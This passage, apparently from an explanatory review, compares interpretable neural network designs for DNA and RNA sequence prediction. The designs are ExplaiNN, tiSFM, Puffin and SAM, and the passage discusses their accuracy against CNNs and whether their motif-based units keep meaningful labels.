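| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Unrestricted deep network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

The additive model was about as accurate as the deep network on the first two tasks, but its error was 14% larger on house prices. Location may be part of the reason. A curve for longitude can add a premium at San Francisco's longitude, but it adds the same premium to every other place at that longitude. A curve for latitude has the same problem, so a model needs to use both coordinates together to single out a city.

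*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent winner. Additive models were also competitive on a separate benchmark of 20 datasets described in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026). But the 2025 review is weak evidence about DNA, because it found that neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, and its median dataset had 1,400 observations and seven features. A one-hot sequence of 200 letters has 800 input numbers, and genomic datasets can contain over a million sequences.

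DNA poses another problem for additive models, which are interpretable only if their features are, as Agarwal and colleagues note. The raw features of a sequence are its letters, and a curve for "T at position 57" would mean little in an enhancer. The model therefore has to learn motifs to use as features.

### One filter per unit

*Convolutional Additive Models* (Saraswat, Novakovsky and colleagues, 2020) solved this by having each small network scan the whole sequence with a single filter. The prediction is a weighted sum of the networks' outputs. ExplaiNN (Novakovsky and colleagues, 2023) has the same basic design, and its small networks are called units.

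The table follows a 200-letter sequence through one ExplaiNN unit. A dense layer is another name for a fully connected layer.

| Step | Operation | Numbers out | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Scores every 19-letter stretch | 182 | About 80 |
| Exponential activation | Magnifies strong matches | 182 | 2 |
| Pooling | Keeps the largest value in every seven positions | 26 | 0 |
| First dense layer | Computes 100 weighted sums, then applies a ReLU | 100 | About 2,900 |
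| Second dense layer | Combines these into one number, then applies a ReLU | 1 | About 100 |

Before each activation, the unit also applies batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard average and spread. During training, the first dense layer sets a random 30% of its outputs to zero at each step, a common way to reduce memorisation of the training data.

A final linear layer then multiplies each unit's output by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. For a task with several outputs, such as the binding of 50 transcription factors, the layer has a separate weight for each pair of unit and factor. A network with 100 units would then have 5,000 final weights, which can be shown in one heatmap.

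The units don't exchange information before the final layer, so no later filter can join half a motif from one unit to half a motif from another. Koo and Eddy found that first-layer filters tend to learn whole motifs when later layers can't assemble them from parts, and ExplaiNN's design imposes that condition. The 19-letter filter is long enough for most motifs.

A unit's sequence logo represents only its filter, which has 76 of the unit's roughly 3,100 adjustable weights. The rest determine how the output depends on the number, strength and location of the matches, and they can reverse the meaning of the logo.

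Saraswat and colleagues found such a reversal in a ten-unit network trained to predict the binding of CTCF, JUND and FOXA1. To make the network easy to interpret, they had forced all the final weights to be zero or positive, so that no unit could lower a prediction. Unit eight's filter resembled the CTCF motif, but the unit was unimportant for predicting CTCF binding and important for predicting JUND and FOXA1 binding.

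To find out why, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the sequences that give the highest or lowest output from a unit, then recombines and mutates them. Sequences evolved to raise unit eight's output were not enriched for any motif compared with random sequences, but those evolved to lower it were rich in CTCF motifs. The unit's dense layers had apparently reversed its filter's response, so a CTCF site lowered the output.

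Unit one had the opposite problem. Its filter matched nothing in JASPAR, but the unit mattered for predicting CTCF. The sequences that maximised its output were rich in motifs of three other proteins, PLAG1, ZNF263 and RREB1. Saraswat and colleagues point out that all three belong, like CTCF, to the large C2H2 zinc finger family. This is a loose explanation, because members of that family bind very different motifs.

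One can test any unit with less effort by inserting its motif into random sequences and checking whether the output rises or falls. Without such a test, a logo and a positive weight don't show that the motif raises the prediction.

### From weights to contributions

The invented example below has three units and predicts whether CTCF binds. Each contribution is the unit's output times its final weight, and the constant is −2.

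| Motif that the filter resembles | Weight | Output, sequence with a CTCF site | Contribution | Output, sequence without one | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.30 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Variant of CTCF | −3.0 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| AP-1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Score, including the constant | | | 1.47 | | −1.45 |

The score is a log-odds, so a score of 1.47 corresponds to a probability of 81% and a score of −1.45 to 19%. The first unit accounts for nearly all of the difference.

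The second unit contributes almost nothing to the prediction for either sequence, because its output is close to zero for both. Its weight alone would suggest that a variant of the CTCF motif strongly discourages CTCF from binding, since it is negative and the largest in absolute terms. But a unit whose output is nearly always close to zero has almost no effect on the training error, so training does little to correct its weight.

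Novakovsky and colleagues found this in a trained ExplaiNN model. Several units with CTCF-like filters had negative weights for CTCF, and some units resembling CEBP and Ets motifs had negative weights for those proteins. The contributions of all these units were negligible.

One measure of a unit's importance for a task is the median of its contributions over the sequences that the network predicted correctly and that drove the unit to at least half of its maximum activation. This median describes how strongly a motif acts where it is present, but not how often it is present, so a rare motif can have the same importance as a common one. Because it excludes sequences that the network predicted incorrectly, it may also miss a unit that causes errors.

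Agarwal and colleagues subtract each unit's average contribution, but this score does not. If a unit gave an output of 2 for every sequence and had a weight of 0.5, it would add 1 to every score, which the model's constant term could cancel. The unit would appear important even though it did not distinguish between sequences. The false mark at position 88 in CMKN's HIV explanations probably has a similar cause. Subtracting each unit's average over the training data would fix the problem in ExplaiNN without changing any prediction.

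Motif contributions add up on the log-odds scale rather than the probability scale. Suppose a sequence without motifs has a score of −4, and each of two motifs adds 2. The predicted probability is 2% with neither motif, 12% with one and 50% with both. Each motif alone raises the probability by 10 percentage points, but together they raise it by 48, even though the model has no interaction between them. Whether motifs "cooperate" therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure their effects.

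### Binding and open chromatin

In the first ExplaiNN benchmark, Novakovsky and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 200 units to predict which of 50 transcription factors bind each 200-letter stretch of open human DNA. The average AUPRC rose with the number of units and levelled off at around 100.

With 100 units, ExplaiNN had a higher average AUPRC than two CNNs with one convolutional layer and a CNN with three, and it outperformed the three-layer CNN for most of the 50 factors. DanQ, which adds recurrent layers to a convolutional one, was slightly better than ExplaiNN.

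Surprisingly, a sum of separate units beat a CNN whose layers can combine motifs freely. Novakovsky and colleagues suggest that ruling out interactions between motifs may act as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting noise. The CNN may also not have been as good as it could have been. Novakovsky and colleagues adapted it from Basset but gave it 100 first-layer filters instead of 300, and they don't describe a search for its best size as they do for ExplaiNN. Nagai and colleagues warn that uneven tuning can distort comparisons between designs in this field. The result is good evidence that ExplaiNN is competitive on this task, but weaker evidence that it is better than a CNN.

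Novakovsky and colleagues also counted the motifs that each network had learned. They grouped the JASPAR motifs into binding modes because many transcription factors bind nearly identical motifs. The 50 factors had 33 modes in total.

| Network and way of reading it | Binding modes recovered, of 33 |
|---|---|
| ExplaiNN with 100 units, filters | 19 |
| ExplaiNN with 300 units, filters | 21 |
| DanQ, filters | 19 |
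| DanQ, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco | 20 |

The three-layer CNN recovered fewer modes. ExplaiNN gave about as complete a list of motifs as post-hoc explanation of DanQ, with far less computation, although both missed more than a third of the modes. DanQ's filters gave as complete a list as ExplaiNN's, perhaps because DanQ pools in windows of 13, within the range where Koo and Eddy's filters learned whole motifs.

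ExplaiNN's advantage is clearer when linking motifs to proteins, because its final weights connect each motif to each protein. In DanQ, Novakovsky and colleagues had to switch off the FOX-like filters one at a time and measure how the predictions changed. The FOX motif was important for FOXA1 by both methods. ExplaiNN's FOX-like unit was also important for the androgen receptor (AR), which fits FOXA1's known role in helping that receptor act in prostate cells.

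ExplaiNN can also be used just to find motifs. Novakovsky and colleagues trained a separate 100-unit network for each of 163 transcription factors, turned each filter into a PWM, and tested how well the PWM alone identified bound sequences. For 139 factors (85%), the best PWM came from one of the ten most important units, which supports ExplaiNN's measure of unit importance. The best PWMs were about as good as those from STREME, a standard motif-finding program, though STREME did better for factors with little data. ExplaiNN was more than 100 times faster for factors with at least 50,000 training sequences.

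*Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities* (Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues, 2025), a later and much larger benchmark, compared ten motif-finding tools on data from five kinds of experiment. ExplaiNN's developers ran ExplaiNN themselves. Nearly all the tools produced the best motif for some proteins, but one, Dimont, produced nearly half of the best motifs. The benchmark compared only the PWMs, not the full networks, which also use a motif's location and number of copies.

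For chromatin accessibility, Novakovsky and colleagues compared ExplaiNN with AI-TAC, a multilayer CNN that other researchers had designed for the same dataset of 81 types of mouse immune cell. They scored each model by the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured accessibility, averaged over stretches of DNA. ExplaiNN with 300 units came within 1 to 2% of AI-TAC, though AI-TAC predicted more of the individual stretches well. Saraswat and colleagues had earlier found similar performance with 300 units of their own design, without any tuning. AI-TAC's average correlation was only 0.36, so both models leave much of the variation unexplained, and the difference between them is small by comparison.

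The final weights reproduced AI-TAC's main biological findings, which the original study had made by switching off the model's filters one by one. GATA-like units had high weights in stem cells, EBF- and PAX-like units in B cells, and CEBP-like units in myeloid cells, a group that includes macrophages.

Novakovsky and colleagues also trained a 400-unit network on measurements of individual pancreatic islet cells, which the original study had grouped into 12 clusters. In agreement with that study, RFX-like units were important in clusters of cells that make a lot of hormone, and AP-1-like units in clusters that make little. Other results did not agree; for example, one Ets-like unit lacked the expected high weight in endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The same group has used ExplaiNN to study mutant forms of the transcription factor IRF4.

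Novakovsky and colleagues suggest two reasons, besides regularisation, why a simple sum does so well on these tasks: interactions between motifs may contribute little in these datasets, or may be so specific to individual enhancers that a model trained across the genome can't learn them. They say that comparing ExplaiNN with a more flexible network can show how much interactions help on a given dataset. This works only if the flexible network is good enough to exploit them.

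Some prediction tasks need even less than a sum of motifs. In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) fitted small interpretable models with at most ten features each, some proposed by a language model. One task was to predict where a particular chemical mark first returns on mouse chromatin after cells have lost it. The best ten-feature models had an AUROC of up to 0.87, and the density of the letter pair CG alone reached 0.84. Models limited to the letters at particular positions reached only 0.64. In a task like this one, the signal is spread over the whole stretch of DNA, so motif logos would describe it only indirectly.

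### Fly enhancers and the limits of a sum

DeepSTARR is a CNN with four convolutional layers that predicts the strength of fruit-fly enhancers from 249 letters of DNA. The data contain two measurements for each sequence, one with a promoter from a housekeeping gene, which is active in nearly all cells, and one with a promoter from a developmental gene. Novakovsky and colleagues trained ExplaiNN on the same data. The table gives each Pearson correlation and its square, which is the share of the variance in measured activity that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains.

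| Enhancer type | ExplaiNN | DeepSTARR |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 0.61 (37%) | 0.68 (46%) |
| Housekeeping | 0.71 (50%) | 0.74 (55%) |

This shortfall is larger than those in the binding and accessibility benchmarks. Novakovsky and colleagues attribute it to interactions between motifs, and they tested whether each network had learned any. They placed one motif in the middle of random sequences, moved a second along them, and recorded how much the predicted activity exceeded what the two motifs would give separately. The motifs belonged to three housekeeping factors, Dref, Ohler1 and Ohler6. As a control, they moved the meaningless string GGGCT instead.

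In DeepSTARR, two different motifs gave more activity when they were close together. In ExplaiNN, the result was similar to the control. This follows from the design. Suppose motif A affects only unit 1 and motif B only unit 2. With outputs *u* and final weights *w*, the score is

$$\beta+w_1u_1(A)+w_2u_2(B)$$

Adding B to a sequence changes only the last term, which doesn't depend on A. The gain from B is therefore the same whether A is next to it, far away or absent.

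Unlike two different motifs, two copies of the same motif can interact, because they pass through the same unit. After pooling, the unit has one number per window, or 26 numbers for a 200-letter sequence and 33 for a fly enhancer. Suppose a window's value is 1 if it contains the motif and 0 otherwise, and a node in the first dense layer adds the values of windows 10 and 12, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. The node outputs 0 if only one of those windows contains a copy, and 1 if both do. With 100 such nodes, a unit can learn that two copies work better together, and roughly how far apart they should be.

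Both networks learned this kind of cooperation for Dref and Ohler6 but gave different results for Ohler1. Novakovsky and colleagues then replaced each unit's dense layers with a single maximum over the whole sequence. This maximum is the same whether a second, equally good copy of the motif is near, far or missing, and this version learned no dependence on distance.

An additive model can still capture some interactions between different motifs, because one filter can cover two motifs that sit side by side. Saraswat and colleagues found a filter that had learned a composite site for the proteins TAL1 and GATA1. Such a filter works for pairs that fit within its length and have a fixed spacing, because a single filter can't match both sites at every spacing if the distance between them varies.

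Saraswat and colleagues also claim to find cooperation in the final weights, which is more doubtful. They trained 20 units to predict the binding of six proteins and clustered the proteins by their weights. TAL1, GATA1 and TEAD4, which work together in the development of red blood cells, formed one cluster, while CTCF, REST and ZNF143 formed the other. Similar weights mean that the same motifs help to predict where these proteins bind. This could happen because the proteins often bind the same stretches of DNA, even if neither affects the other's binding, and an additive model doesn't distinguish this from cooperation.

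Duncan, Mitchell and Moses (2024), working in a separate laboratory, trained both designs on the fly data in *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics*, with 256 units for ExplaiNN. Their DeepSTARR reached correlations of 0.661 for developmental enhancers and 0.741 for housekeeping enhancers. The developmental score is about 0.02 below the one Novakovsky and colleagues report for DeepSTARR. Retraining in a different laboratory can therefore account for a difference of that size, but hardly for the whole gap of 0.07 on developmental enhancers.

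Duncan and colleagues then varied the training data by replacing fly sequences with the corresponding sequences from related species, assuming that most of them still work the same way. After a final round of training on the original sequences, DeepSTARR's correlations rose to 0.689 and 0.779. ExplaiNN improved less than DeepSTARR, and also less than a third network, Motif DeepSTARR, which has a single layer of 256 filters, each 19 letters long, followed by dense layers that can mix the outputs of all the filters. Motif DeepSTARR is the closest of their designs to an ExplaiNN without the additive constraint, so its larger gain supports the view that the constraint limits ExplaiNN's accuracy. It also suggests that the constraint may reduce accuracy more as the training data improve.

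*Quantifying the impact of genetic mutations on enhancer dynamics* also attributes a deep network's advantage to motif syntax, after finding that the network consistently outperformed a linear classifier at predicting enhancer activity. But a deep network can also model other things that a linear classifier can't, such as a nonlinear response to a single motif, so the gap alone doesn't show how much interactions matter.

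An additive model can include interactions if it has extra terms for pairs of features. These models, called GA²Ms, preserve some interpretability, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms*, because a person can still plot each pair's effect as a surface. Agarwal and colleagues mention an approach that keeps at most ten of the most important pairs. Pair terms are difficult to use for sequences because 100 units form 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair's effect may also depend on the order, orientation and spacing of the two motifs. The network in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* gives up the strict sum and uses attention layers to learn these dependencies.

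### Units that are whole networks

Proteins from the same family often bind almost identical motifs, so a logo can't show which of these proteins a unit stands for. Novakovsky and colleagues tried to separate such proteins by replacing each ExplaiNN unit with a complete DanQ network. They trained 350 DanQ networks, each to predict where one transcription factor binds in the mouse genome. They then kept these networks fixed and learned only how to combine their outputs to predict accessibility in the 81 immune cell types.

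| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Frozen DanQ units and a final linear layer | 0.335 |
| Frozen DanQ units with small dense layers added after each | 0.343 |
| AI-TAC | 0.360 |

The two versions were about 7% and 5% below AI-TAC, even though their 350 networks had learned from a large amount of extra binding data. The units did distinguish related proteins. Those for Irf4 and Irf8 were important in different groups of immune cells, as expected from the biology. The Pax5 unit was important in B cells, while the units for Pax3 and Pax7, which regulate muscle development, contributed almost nothing. (Novakovsky and colleagues also tried starting ordinary ExplaiNN filters from JASPAR motifs.)

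These units are less interpretable than ordinary motif units. Each has a name that a biologist understands, and the final sum is still exact. The Irf4 unit's contribution, for example, is a known weight times its predicted Irf4 binding. But that prediction comes from 320 filters and two recurrent layers, so a researcher can't tell from the model's weights which letters of the sequence produced it. Finding out requires a post-hoc method, applied to one DanQ network at a time.

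The unit named "Pax5" may also respond to more than the Pax5 motif. Researchers have to measure Pax5 binding in cells that contain the protein, which are likely to be B cells. The sequences it binds there will also contain motifs of other proteins active in B cells, such as EBF1. Novakovsky and colleagues took the unbound examples from a general atlas of accessible mouse DNA, so a network could distinguish bound from unbound sequences partly by recognising B-cell DNA in general. The "Pax5" unit would then help to predict accessibility in B cells even if Pax5 itself did little. Testing the unit on sequences with the Pax5 motif removed would help to show how much it depends on that motif.

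The units also varied in quality, with AUPRCs for binding from 0.51 for E4f1 to 0.96 for Snai2 and a median of 0.78. If half of a network's examples were bound, an AUPRC of 0.51 would be hardly better than guessing, and one could infer little about the protein from a low contribution by that unit.

### Replacing dense layers with effect curves

The dense layers in an ExplaiNN unit determine how a motif's location affects the output, but they are hard to display. Puffin (Dudnyk, Cai and colleagues, 2024, *Sequence basis of transcription initiation in the human genome*) represents this effect with a curve instead. The model predicts how much transcription (the copying of DNA into RNA) starts at each letter near a human promoter.

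Puffin first scans the sequence for a small set of patterns. Each pattern has its own curve, which gives its effect on every letter around it. Write *a*<sub>m</sub>(*p*) for the strength of the match to pattern *m* at position *p*, and *c*<sub>m</sub>(*d*) for the pattern's effect at a distance of *d* letters. Leaving out some details, the score at position *i* is

$$s(i)=\beta+\sum_m\sum_p a_m(p)\,c_m(i-p)$$

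The effects add on a logarithmic scale, so they multiply on the scale of transcription itself. The TATA box, for example, is a motif that typically lies about 30 letters before the start of transcription. Suppose its curve is 1.5 at a distance of 30 letters and 0.2 at 20, and a second motif adds 0.5 over the whole area. The total is then 2.0 at 30 letters and 0.7 at 20, which with natural logarithms means that the two motifs together raise transcription about 7.4-fold and 2.0-fold.

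Anyone can read such a model from two pictures per pattern, a logo and a curve. The curve shows where a motif starts transcription and where it has little effect. Dudnyk and colleagues concluded that a small set of patterns and simple rules explains initiation at most human promoters, and that each pattern has its own position-specific effect. But the basic sum has no term for cooperation, not even the kind between two copies of one motif that ExplaiNN's dense layers can learn.

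## What happens when units start from known motifs?

Most of the networks described so far learn their filters from random starting weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards which motif, if any, each unit represents. Copying known motifs into the filters before training labels every unit from the start, but the designer must then decide whether training may change the filters. On immune-cell data, ExplaiNN predicted much less accurately with fixed database motifs than with learned filters. Letting training adjust the motifs recovered most of the lost accuracy, but more than a third of the units then no longer matched the motifs they were named after. Two other networks, tiSFM and SAM, limit this drift in different ways.

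### Copying a database into the filters

Novakovsky and colleagues ran this test on the accessibility data for 81 mouse immune cell types. They resized all 746 vertebrate motifs in the 2020 release of JASPAR to 19 letters. Adding each motif's reverse complement, which is the same site read from the opposite DNA strand (GTCA for TGAC), gave them 1,492 filters. They also built smaller networks of 300 to 1,000 units, choosing motifs as unlike one another as possible.

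Subtracting 0.25 from each letter's probability turned each motif into a filter. For the TGAC motif, this gives the preferred letter a weight of 0.45 and the others −0.15, so a perfect site scores 1.8 and each mismatch lowers the score by 0.6. The log-odds weights of a standard PWM rank sites for TGAC in the same order, because every position in that motif is equally strict. The rankings may differ when some positions are stricter than others. At a position where the preferred letter has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, a mismatch lowers the log-odds score 2.4 times as much as a mismatch in TGAC does, but it lowers the filter's score only 1.6 times as much. The filters therefore penalize mismatches relatively less than a PWM does at the positions where the protein tolerates them least.

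With the filters frozen, training could adjust only the dense layers and the final weights. The largest network had enough capacity, with more than four million adjustable weights in its dense layers alone, but it still did much worse than AI-TAC and a 300-unit ExplaiNN trained from scratch. Some units still made biological sense. For example, the unit set to the motif of Lef1, a protein that helps establish T cells, was important for predicting accessibility in T cells.

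Novakovsky and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the many JASPAR motifs that belong to proteins irrelevant to immune cells. This can only be part of the reason, because the largest network contained every vertebrate motif in the collection, including those that matter in immune cells, and training could give the irrelevant units small weights. More likely, the relevant motifs were not quite the patterns that best predict accessibility. The forgiving conversion may have made this worse.

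When Novakovsky and colleagues let training change the filters, accuracy approached AI-TAC's, but over 35% of the filters no longer resembled their starting motifs (by Tomtom's q-value cutoff of 0.05). One started as the TFAP2C motif. With frozen filters, that unit contributed nothing in any type of immune cell. After training, it was important in B cells, and its logo resembled the motif of EBF1, a protein that B cells need to keep their identity. Both motifs have a run of C followed a few letters later by a run of G, so the filter probably needed only a small change.

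Anyone who trusted the original label would wrongly conclude that TFAP2C opens chromatin in B cells. Rerunning Tomtom after training catches the error, but then the researcher is naming units after the fact, as with any learned filter, and the database has provided only a good starting point.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Biologically relevant transfer learning improves transcription factor binding prediction* (2021), shows the benefit of a good starting point. The group first trained a network to predict the binding of many transcription factors, then trained it further on a single new one. For the protein HNF4A, which was absent from the first round, four existing filters changed during the second round until they resembled its motifs, as the researchers wanted. The final network had six HNF4A-like filters, compared with three in a network trained from scratch, and had learned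 both ways the protein binds.

### tiSFM, layer by layer

Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues (2023), in *An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning*, designed tiSFM, a network whose units keep their motifs from the first layer to the last. They set its filters to 862 motifs of mouse transcription factors from the CIS-BP database. They trained the rest of the network with these filters frozen, then unfroze them and refined them lightly over about ten more epochs. They also report results for the frozen version.

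Each filter scans a 300-letter sequence and produces match scores. The network multiplies these scores by a learned scale, adds a learned offset, and passes them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means roughly "site present". Each motif has its own scale and offset, and therefore its own cutoff and steepness.

The next layer reduces each motif's row of values to a single number. If *x*<sub>p</sub> is the value at position *p*, the pooled score is

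$$\bar x=\sum_p x_p\,\frac{e^{\alpha x_p}}{\sum_q e^{\alpha x_q}}$$

where α is a learned number for that motif. At α = 0 this is the plain average, and as α grows it approaches the maximum. The table shows the result for four positions, with a value of 0.9 at each match and 0.1 elsewhere.

| α | One match | Two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

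A second copy of the motif raises the score when α is small, but only the best copy counts when α is large. In the trained network, α was strongly correlated with how specific a motif was, and CTCF, whose motif is long and distinctive, had the largest α. Balcı and colleagues had expected this because proteins that bind weakly depend more on having several sites. The correlation also has a purely statistical explanation. About two thirds of random 300-letter sequences contain a perfect copy of a motif as short as TGAC, so the best match does little to distinguish one sequence from another, and an average is more informative whatever the protein does.

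A further layer lets motifs affect one another. It multiplies the pooled score of motif *i* by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on all the other scores:

$$x_i^{\text{out}}=x_i\;\sigma\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j\Big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid and *A*<sub>ij</sub> is the learned influence of motif *j* on motif *i*. If nothing influences a motif with a score of 0.8, the factor is 0.5 and the output is 0.40. If a second motif scores 0.9 and has an influence of 3, the first motif's output rises to 0.75. With an influence of −3, it falls to 0.05. Since this happens after pooling, the layer's input shows which motifs are present but not their distance or orientation. The influences are also the same in every cell type, although two proteins can only interact in cells that make both.

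Finally, a linear layer gives each motif a weight for each output. Some versions also have an attention layer before the filters. It adds information from the surrounding sequence to each letter's column of numbers. The filters then no longer scan the plain sequence, so their match scores are harder to interpret.

### How accurate is tiSFM?

Balcı and colleagues compared tiSFM with AI-TAC on the same immune-cell dataset of 512,596 stretches of DNA. The complete tiSFM predicted accessibility better in every group of cells, whether its filters were frozen or refined. The version without attention or interactions also beat AI-TAC after refinement. Modeling interactions between motifs improved accuracy more than attention did, and attention slightly reduced accuracy when the filters were refined.

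However, tiSFM's designers compared it with AI-TAC on a different task from the one AI-TAC was built for. They averaged the 81 cell types into eight lineages, predicted how accessible a stretch of DNA was in one lineage relative to the others, and used a different training objective. They retrained AI-TAC under these conditions, so the comparison is direct, but AI-TAC's design had been optimised for the original task and tiSFM's had not. On the new task, all the models explained only about a fifth of the variance on average. The result is good evidence that a network of named motifs can match a CNN on this kind of data, and weaker evidence that it is better.

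The result also seems to contradict ExplaiNN's, where frozen motifs failed badly on the same cells. The two tests used different motif databases, filter weights and outputs, any of which might explain the discrepancy. The interaction layer might also explain it. CIS-BP contains many near-duplicate motifs, and a layer that lets one variant strengthen or weaken another could improve an imperfect match. If so, some of the "interactions" compensate for poor motifs and don't reflect proteins working together.

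tiSFM has 1,037,112 parameters and AI-TAC has 2,974,908. Without its filters tiSFM apparently has 829,752, though the wording of the paper is muddled on this point. Most of them are in the interaction layer, since a table of influences between 862 motifs has 743,044 entries. Balcı and colleagues call the network totally interpretable, and each entry does have a definite meaning, but nobody will read three quarters of a million of them. They summarise the table by adding up each motif's influence on all the others.

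That sum shows that the final weights don't fully describe the model. CTCF had the most influence on other motifs but was not among the most important motifs for any lineage. Cxxc1 and Ikzf1 also had strong influence but small final weights. Balcı and colleagues reasonably suggest that CTCF can't distinguish between cell types because it is active in all of them. The Cxxc1 motif is built around the letter pair CG, which is common in promoters, so its unit may mainly measure how much CG a sequence contains rather than anything specific to the protein Cxxc1.

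### Do tiSFM's names survive refinement?

After the extra epochs, 92% of tiSFM's filters were still closer to their own starting motif than to any other. ExplaiNN's result looks much worse, but it comes from a different test. For ExplaiNN, Novakovsky and colleagues tested whether each filter still matched its starting motif significantly, whereas for tiSFM, Balcı and colleagues checked which of the starting motifs was nearest. A filter can change a lot and still be nearest to its starting motif, while a filter whose motif has a near-duplicate in the database can fail the nearest-motif test after a tiny change. For example, the filter that started as Dlx1 ended up closest to Dlx3, a different protein from the same family.

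Balcı and colleagues also report a mean squared difference of 0.04 between the old and new weights, so a typical weight changed by about 0.2. That would be a small change for a log-odds score but a considerable one for a probability.

The order of training probably helped limit the drift. In the unfrozen ExplaiNN, the filters could change from the first step, when the dense layers above them were still random and the errors were large. In tiSFM, the filters could change only after the upper layers had adapted to the database motifs. By then the errors were smaller, so updates were less likely to turn a filter into something else.

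Even an unchanged motif can be labeled with the wrong protein. tiSFM consistently gave Hoxc9 a high weight in blood stem cells, where it has no established role. Hoxa9 does have one, and its motif is nearly the same. Balcı and colleagues think Hoxa9 is most likely responsible, and they suggest checking which candidates the cells produce.

Many other motif names matched known biology. The motifs for Pax5 and Ebf1 in B cells, Cebp and Sfpi1 in myeloid cells, and Rorc in innate lymphoid cells had weights among the ten largest in all ten cross-validation runs. In a second experiment, tiSFM predicted how accessibility changes as one cell type develops into another. It explained only about 5% of the variance on average, but one of the better-predicted changes was the split between CD4 and CD8 T cells. For that split, it gave a negative weight to Zbtb7b, a protein that represses the CD8 fate. The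 model had not revealed this when it predicted the T cells as a single group.

### SAM: restricting the sites instead of the weights

SAM (Sparse Adjusted Motif), a 2024 model, predicts where the cell splices RNA. Proteins that bind the RNA near a possible splice site can promote or prevent its use, and SAM starts from laboratory measurements of which sequences 79 of these proteins prefer. The network has three parts. The first recognises the splice-site signals themselves, from 9 letters around the start of an intron and 23 around its end. The second locates binding sites for the 79 proteins. The third, called the aggregator, uses only the outputs of the other two to predict which candidates are real splice sites.

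Accuracy here is the share of a model's top-ranked positions that are real splice sites, taking as many positions as there are real sites. The splice-site signals alone reach 26.5% for intron starts and 23.5% for intron ends. SAM, which adds the binding sites and the aggregator, reaches 67.2%. Part of that gain comes from the aggregator, which combines information over long distances and can match the start of an exon to its end.

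The aggregator is a flexible network with attention and recurrent layers, and its developers mostly treat it as a black box. Such a network could reconstruct the RNA sequence from the binding scores and learn splicing from that, in which case the names of the 79 units would mean nothing. To prevent this, SAM has a sparse layer, which sets every score below a threshold to zero. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) introduced this method. Training starts with 75% of the scores allowed through and cuts that share by a quarter each time the network reaches a target accuracy, until 0.18% remain after 21 cuts.

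A rate of 0.18% is low enough to keep the sparse layer under 1.91 bits per letter, the limit that the developers set for compressing the sequence. A yes-or-no signal that is "yes" 0.18% of the time carries at most 0.019 bits per letter, and the strength of each site adds about 2 bits, or 0.0036 bits per letter on average. Multiplying the total by 79 proteins gives 1.79 bits per letter, which is only slightly below the limit. A separate network used to recover the sequence from the sparse layer got 59% of the letters right, compared with about 25% for guessing, so a good deal of the sequence still gets through, though not enough to rebuild it.

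To adjust the motifs, the developers restrict the sites a unit may mark but leave its weights free. The laboratory motif first picks out twice as many sites as the unit will keep, so a unit that can mark 1,000 sites must choose them from the motif's best 2,000. A small network that reads 21 letters around each site then raises or lowers its score, and the sparse layer keeps the top half. A unit therefore cannot change from TFAP2C to EBF1, for example, unless EBF1's sites are already among TFAP2C's. The developers compared three versions under a faster training scheme that usually lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points.

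| Binding units | Splice sites correct |
|---|---|
| Fixed laboratory motifs | 65.3% |
| Flexible units trained on the laboratory binding data, then frozen | 64.1% |
| Flexible units adjusted while learning to predict splicing | 78.6% |

The units in the middle row have the same flexible form as the adjusted ones and describe the laboratory data better than the fixed motifs do, but they don't improve the prediction of splicing. The gain of 13 points must therefore come from training on splicing itself. The adjusted units may have learned how the proteins bind in living cells, or something else that helps to predict splicing but has little to do with the proteins they are named after.

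### The swap test

SAM's developers tested whether adjusting the motifs had changed what the units meant by exchanging parts between networks. They replaced every non-zero binding score with 1, so that the units marked only where sites were, and retrained the aggregator on the fixed motifs in this form. They then gave it the adjusted motifs, which it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from about 68% to about 71%, whereas it would have stayed level or fallen if the adjusted units had come to mean something new.

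The adjusted units are therefore better versions of the fixed units, at least as this aggregator uses them. But the swap recovered only a small part of the gain. With their own aggregator and the same simplified scores, the adjusted motifs would probably reach the high seventies, since the simplification lowered their performance by 1 to 3 points. The rest of the gain, perhaps two thirds, appears only when the aggregator has trained with the adjusted units. The aggregator may have learned to use better information or a private code shared with the units, and the test can't distinguish between these. The test also gives only one number for all 79 units, so a few could have changed their meaning while the others improved.

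Independent measurements give some support to the names. For the 18 proteins with both laboratory binding data and eCLIP data, the developers tested the motifs on the eCLIP data, which they had not used to train SAM. eCLIP is an assay that finds where a protein touches RNA in living cells. They also trained motifs directly on the eCLIP data to serve as a ceiling. The adjusted motifs closed about half of the gap between the fixed motifs and this ceiling in exons, but only about a tenth of it in introns. They still recognised the sequences that the proteins had bound in the laboratory as well as the fixed motifs did. These results are averages over proteins, and the other 61 of the 79 proteins had no such test in cells.

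Another check was whether proteins acted as biologists expect. SR proteins usually promote the use of an exon they bind, and hnRNP proteins usually suppress it. In SAM, 16 of 23 of these proteins did so. The results were similar with fixed motifs, so they support the model as a whole but not the adjustment of its motifs.

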